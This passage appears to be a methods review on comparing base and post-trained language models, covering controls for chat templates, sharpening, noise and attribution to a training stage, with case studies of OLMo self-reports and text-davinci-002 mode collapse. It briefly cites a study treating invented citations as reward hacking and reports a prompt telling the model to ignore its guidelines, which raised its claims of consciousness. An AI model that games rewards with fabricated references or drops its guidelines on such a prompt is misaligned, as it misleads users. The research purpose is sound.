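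The researcher should therefore begin by confirming that both versions receive identical token IDs within each format and that the model files can't change during the study. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study, ties every open checkpoint to an exact version of its files and every commercial model to a dated snapshot. The researcher should then report the option mass for all four combinations, because a template can change how often a reply opens with a listed answer.

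The sharpening baseline tests whether a general concentration of probability could produce the same result. Suppose the base version with the template gives 0.20 to the refusal opening and 0.05 to each of sixteen other tokens. Raising these probabilities to the power of 4.1 and rescaling them increases the refusal opening's probability to 0.95, so sharpening alone could explain the effect of tuning in the chat format. On plain text, the refusal opening is the base version's least likely token, and the same power would reduce its probability from 0.01 to less than one in a million. Its actual probability after tuning is 0.38, which sharpening can't explain, but a researcher who had tested only the chat format could not have ruled sharpening out.

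A general tendency to give one answer needs a similar baseline. Laubrock used signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell two classes apart from the judge's bias towards one answer. For refusals, if $H$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests and $F$ the rate on harmless ones, the ability to separate them is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a rate to the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. A version that simply became readier to refuse everything would have higher values of $H$ and $F$ but the same $d'$. The average refusal rates that Kissane and colleagues measured give a $d'$ of about 1.8 for the base versions and 3.2 for the chat versions, so the chat versions separated the two kinds of request better.

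Scoring the same tokens twice shows how much of a difference could be numerical noise. An interaction is especially sensitive to noise because it combines four measurements. If each log-odds value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error of the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.10. An interaction of 0.2 on a single prompt would therefore be weak evidence, though averaging over many prompts would reduce the error.

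The next control is to test the models with several prompt formats. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave base and tuned models the same prompt, then retested 21 tuned models with questions in their own templates because the shared prompt could have put them at a disadvantage. If a difference has the same direction in every format but varies in size, as in Li's comparison of Qwen2.5 models, the study can claim the direction and should report a range for the size.

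Intervals should then cover both prompts and formats. The researcher first calculates the difference between the versions for each prompt in each format, which removes variation that affects both versions equally. If the average differences vary between prompts with a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$ and between formats with a standard deviation of $\sigma_f$, the standard error with $n$ prompts and $m$ formats is roughly

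$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{m}}$$

This leaves out a usually smaller term for prompts that react differently to particular formats. With $\sigma_p = 2$, $\sigma_f = 0.8$, 400 prompts and one format, the standard error is 0.81, whereas an interval calculated over prompts alone would use 0.10. Ten times as many prompts would reduce the standard error only to 0.80, but eight formats with the original 400 prompts would reduce it to 0.30.

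*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tested whether base and post-trained models reproduced the direction of 141 differences between groups of people. It paired the two versions by using the same resampled questions for both, and widened the intervals to account for comparing seven model families. Only Llama 3.1 changed clearly, with an increase of 16.0 percentage points. The other six changes ranged from −3.5 to +7.4 points, and the paper treats them all as unresolved.

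Related prompts are not independent evidence. Laubrock grouped each human text with all the AI texts derived from it and resampled whole groups.

The final control is to sample complete replies for every combination and classify them. If the tuned version's refusal opening has a probability of 0.95 but only 60% of its replies refuse, the claim about behaviour should use the 60%. The classifier also needs checking on each version separately. Šekrst (2026) reapplied her classification rules to the stored replies from *Who Put the I in AI?*, and the original labels matched the new ones for 80.4% of the base version's replies and about 92% of the tuned versions' replies. An earlier script had apparently read only the first sentence of each reply. Because the match rates differed, relying on the original labels could have distorted the comparison between versions.

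### A result that survived a change of format

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and measured how much probability language models gave to the participants' responses. In almost every direct comparison, the base version predicted people better than its post-trained successor. The effects were consistent but small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models. The researchers also tested two alternative explanations for this result.

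The lack of a chat template can't explain why the instruction-tuned models predicted people less well. The main comparison gave every model a plain transcript without a template, but when Binz and colleagues added the templates, the tuned models did even worse, especially in the Qwen3 family.

The other possible explanation was that post-trained models are more deterministic. A sharper distribution gives less probability to uncommon human choices, so its predictions can get worse even if the ranking of the options stays the same. If sharpening were the only change, the most probable option should match the human choice as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often in the post-trained models, on experiments with a fixed set of choices. They rightly conclude that determinism can't be the only cause, but it could still account for much of the difference. Fitting a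 separate temperature to each model, as Moon did for calibration, would show how much of the difference remains.

The study measures how well models predict people, which is the right measure for simulating human participants. It doesn't show what an assistant would choose if given the same decision. The title is also broader than the evidence, because further training can make a model's predictions more human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier part of the same collection, predicted people better on new tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

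### A result that mostly disappeared

Šekrst's study of what models say about themselves had a very different outcome. She put ten questions, such as "Are you conscious?", to the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 after each stage of training. Her main runs used raw text for the base version and chat templates for the tuned versions, which she then tested again on raw text. The figures are percentages of 1,250 replies in the first row and of 250 replies for each of the two ways of asking.

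| | Base, raw | SFT, raw / chat | DPO, raw / chat | Final, raw / chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls itself an AI | 1.8 | 7.1 / 31.1 | 5.5 / 33.5 | 5.2 / 33.8 |
| Says no to a plain question | 41.2 | 44.0 / 44.0 | 42.0 / 61.2 | 36.0 / 58.8 |
| Says yes to a plain question | 30.0 | 27.2 / 25.2 | 26.0 / 12.4 | 32.4 / 8.0 |
| Says no after being told it has no inner life | 53.6 | 52.8 / 96.0 | 50.0 / 92.0 | 48.8 / 92.0 |

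In the last row, the usual comparison shows denials of an inner life rising from 53.6% to 92.0%, but on raw text the final version denied an inner life slightly less often than the base version did. In the first row, the final version called itself an AI nearly nineteen times as often as the base version with the template, but only about three times as often on raw text. Anyone who claims that post-training taught this model to deny an inner life therefore has to mention the chat template.

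Šekrst interprets the template as a gate that activates a policy learned in training. This is plausible, but she didn't run the base version with the template, so her results don't rule out that the words "user" and "assistant" would change its answers too. As she notes, the repeated runs show how much the format could matter, but they don't isolate the effect of training, because raw text is unusual input for the tuned versions.

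Another of Šekrst's measures used raw text at every stage. She took the probabilities of six possible next words after "As an AI language model, I don't have" and renormalised them to add up to one. From the base version to the SFT version, "feelings" rose from 0.0013 to 0.246, "access" fell from 0.963 to 0.242, and "opinions" went from far below "access" to above it, at 0.297. She describes this as a flattening of the distribution, but flattening alone would keep the words in the same order, so SFT must also have changed how the model ranks some of them.

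The probability of "feelings" increased about 200-fold after SFT, but this factor depends on which base checkpoint is used for comparison. From 147 billion training tokens onwards, the probability varied between 0.0006 and 0.0164 across base checkpoints, so the increase could be anywhere from 15-fold to 410-fold. The increase is still large compared with the variation between checkpoints, so the conclusion that SFT raised the probability is sound.

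### Attributing a change to a training stage

If developers release a checkpoint after every stage, a researcher can divide the total change in log-odds into steps:

$$L_{\text{final}} - L_{\text{base}} = (L_{\text{SFT}} - L_{\text{base}}) + (L_{\text{DPO}} - L_{\text{SFT}}) + (L_{\text{final}} - L_{\text{DPO}})$$

Every version of the model needs to be tested in the same format. Otherwise, the effect of a format change may be attributed to the training stage where it occurred. In Šekrst's main runs, the switch from raw text to a template coincided with SFT. The effect of a later stage can also depend on the format. With the template, DPO reduced the share of plain questions the model answered with yes from 25.2% to 12.4%. On raw text, the share fell only from 27.2% to 26.0%.

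The two checkpoints must also come immediately before and after the training stage being tested. When Šekrst told the model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 3 of 25 replies after SFT and in 19 of 25 in the final version. The final version had been through both DPO and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these two figures which stage caused the increase.

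Researchers can't isolate even the overall effect of post-training in closed models without a base version. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tests whether post-training makes models invent more references. It uses three sequences of open checkpoints because a comparison among closed models can't separate the effect of post-training from other differences between the models. Two of the sequences start from Llama 3.1 models and use the same training recipe at different sizes, so the study covers only two recipes. More prompts would make its estimates more precise, but testing whether the result applies to post-training in general would require more recipes.

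Knowing which training stage changed a model's behaviour doesn't identify what in that stage caused the change. Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT reduced diversity by very different amounts in two lines of Olmo 3 trained on different data. Laubrock tested the role of data directly by fine-tuning models on datasets that were identical except that one included 2,000 additional, correctly labelled judgements of whether a news text came from a human or an AI. The additional data improved the models' judgements of newspaper and textbook texts but made their answers on chat messages systematically wrong. Since the rest of the training data was the same, this is causal evidence that a small part of the SFT data can determine how a model answers, and that the effect can reverse on another kind of text.

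### The case of text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer every time to questions such as "are bugs real?", often giving single tokens a probability above 99%. The older base model, davinci, gave varied answers. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, but text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The original title attributed the change to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as many researchers once did, but OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002.

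The post included some of the right controls. The order in which text-davinci-002 ranked the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's, so sharpening alone couldn't explain the difference. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. The model's choice of numbers became fairly even when the prompt imitated a Python session, so the effect also depended on the format.

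The explanation was wrong, however, because OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. After discussing the model's behaviour for months, janus learned this from several sources and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). A reader then pointed to OpenAI's newly published list of training methods. According to that list, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given the highest score, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning.

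This still left some doubt about the cause. Another reader reported that, according to OpenAI's Jan Leike, the highly rated outputs came mostly from previously tuned models. If one of those models had been trained with reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on its outputs could have reproduced its behaviour.

In 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compared the entropy of the three models' choices among the numbers from 0 to 100. Readers pointed out that the base model for both tuned models was code-davinci-002 rather than davinci, so the original comparison had also used the wrong base model. On the original prompt, the model trained with reinforcement learning did not concentrate its choices on 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. OpenAI's interface returned only some of the probabilities, so the entropy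 estimates have wide uncertainty ranges.

The follow-up is good evidence that RLHF did not cause text-davinci-002's behaviour, but a few prompts that ask for a number can't show that RLHF preserves variety in general. One reader objected that entropy at a single token can miss repetition in longer texts. A model's word choices may vary even if every story it writes ends at a wedding party. The follow-up later acknowledged that the GPT-4 report gave an example of RLHF lowering entropy.

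### The least evidence for each kind of claim

The minimum controls a study needs depend on how much it claims about the weights, the format and the cause.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The versions give this text different probabilities | Identical token IDs, the same software and precision, and a difference larger than the noise in repeated scoring |
| The versions differ on this kind of prompt in one format | The same evidence for many prompts, paired by prompt, with an interval and the format named |
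| Tuning changed which answers the model prefers | Option mass for both versions, and a change across many questions that a single sharpening factor can't reproduce |
| The difference comes from the weights and not the template | Both versions in one shared format, plus the tuned version in its template |
| Tuning has a larger effect inside the template | All four combinations of weights and format, on a scale chosen for a stated reason |
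| Users of the tuned version will see more refusals than users of the base version | Sampled and classified replies from both versions, in the formats and with the settings that users have |
| Tuning changed the model's behaviour in general | Sampled replies in several formats, the same direction with more than one readout, and intervals over prompts and formats |
| A particular stage produced the change | Checkpoints from immediately before and after that stage, in the same format, with a documented training method |
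| A particular kind of data or training causes such changes | Training runs that differ only in that respect, repeated in several model families |
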